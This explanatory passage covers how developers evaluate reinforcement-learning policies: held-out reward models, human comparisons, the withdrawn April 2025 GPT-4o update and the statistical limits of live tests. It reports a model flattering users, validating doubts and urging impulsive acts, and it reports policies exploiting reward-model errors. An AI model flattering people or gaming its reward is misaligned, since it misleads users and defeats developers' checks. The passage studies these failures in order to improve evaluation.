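A developer can check a trained policy before any user sees it. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second, which had played no part in training the policies. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors peculiar to the first. Policies trained against larger reward models were less prone to this.

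The second reward model can reveal only errors that the two don't share. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winning response scored 2.50 and its true quality averaged 1.25. A second reward model with independent errors would give it 1.25 on average and reveal the whole overestimate. If the two models shared half their error variance, the second would give it about 1.88, and the developer would see only half the overestimate. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two models may fail in the same way. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if those workers tended to reward flattery, both models probably did too.

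Comparing saved versions of the policy with human judges avoids this weakness. Bai and colleagues call it the rigorous way to study robustness, and it showed that their policy improved less than the reward model predicted. But it takes more work. An 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one version 55% of the time requires about 800 comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected 4,400 a week, enough to test about five pairs of versions. The judges can also share the blind spots of the people who labelled the training data, especially if they are the same people.

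### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a policy that passed its offline and live tests but still failed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained and reviewed the update.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. Engineers often tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate update.

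The April candidate combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also thought the user feedback probably made the shift towards flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

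For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the main reward's weight, even if neither signal has changed.

The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review:

- **Offline evaluations** covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
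- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could influence a launch, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
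- **A small live test** suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the update. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

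The live test was a flawed check on this update because it measured success partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had just added to the reward. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that uses those ratings counts the flattery as an improvement. This is the same problem as two reward models with shared errors, with real users in place of the second model. Testing with ten times as many users would have reduced the noise in the result but not this error.

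The time span was also too short. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy the model's compliments at first but stop trusting it after repeated flattery.

OpenAI changed its procedure in response. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the live test looks good. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes offer a new version first to volunteers willing to give detailed feedback. Having concluded that no launch is small, it also promised to announce even subtle updates.

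Giving testers more weight is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If that happens often, blocking every update that makes testers uneasy would stop many good ones. A more practical rule is to treat unease as a reason to measure something new. If a tester says a model seems too agreeable, a developer can quickly check how often it endorses a user's wrong answer, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models.

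### What a live test can't measure

A live test checks a system only against the measures its designers chose. Bing's click yield counts clicks per search page, so a platform could raise it by showing more ads until users got tired of them. Tracking searches per user as well guards against this. In its live test, eBay's pointwise model raised ad revenue but reduced user engagement. Hallman's team could see this only because it had measured both.

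Rare harms are difficult to detect even with the right measure. Suppose the old version of a chatbot gives dangerous encouragement in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the new version does so in 2 of every 100,000. A test with 50,000 conversations on the new version has about a 37% chance of containing no such case. Detecting the doubling with 80% probability would take about 2.4 million conversations in each group, and someone would have to find the bad ones. Detecting a rise in approval from 70% to 71% would take only about 33,000 in each group. If the new version went to 500 million people who each had one conversation a week, it would cause an extra 5,000 cases every week.

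Offline testing is much more efficient if the developer knows which slice of conversations to test. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a person in crisis, the same harm affects 1% of those conversations with the old version and 2% with the new one. The developer could detect that difference with about 2,300 crisis prompts per version, without exposing any real user to the harm.

Adding users to a live test doesn't help it detect slow harms. If a chatbot gradually makes people dependent on it, a one-week test with a million users will miss the effect, and developers may mistake the extra use for success. A control group that stays on the old version for six months could reveal the dependence, but only after the other users have had the new version for just as long. Developers can shorten the wait by surveying a sample of both groups about sleep, friendships or confidence in their own decisions,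 provided they choose the questions before the test begins.

Live tests collect data from users, so they miss some harms to other people. If a chatbot encourages a user to send a cruel message or quit a job on impulse, the test doesn't include the person who receives the message or the family that depends on the salary. The user may even give the response a thumbs-up. To count these effects, a developer needs people to read a sample of conversations and judge the likely consequences for others.
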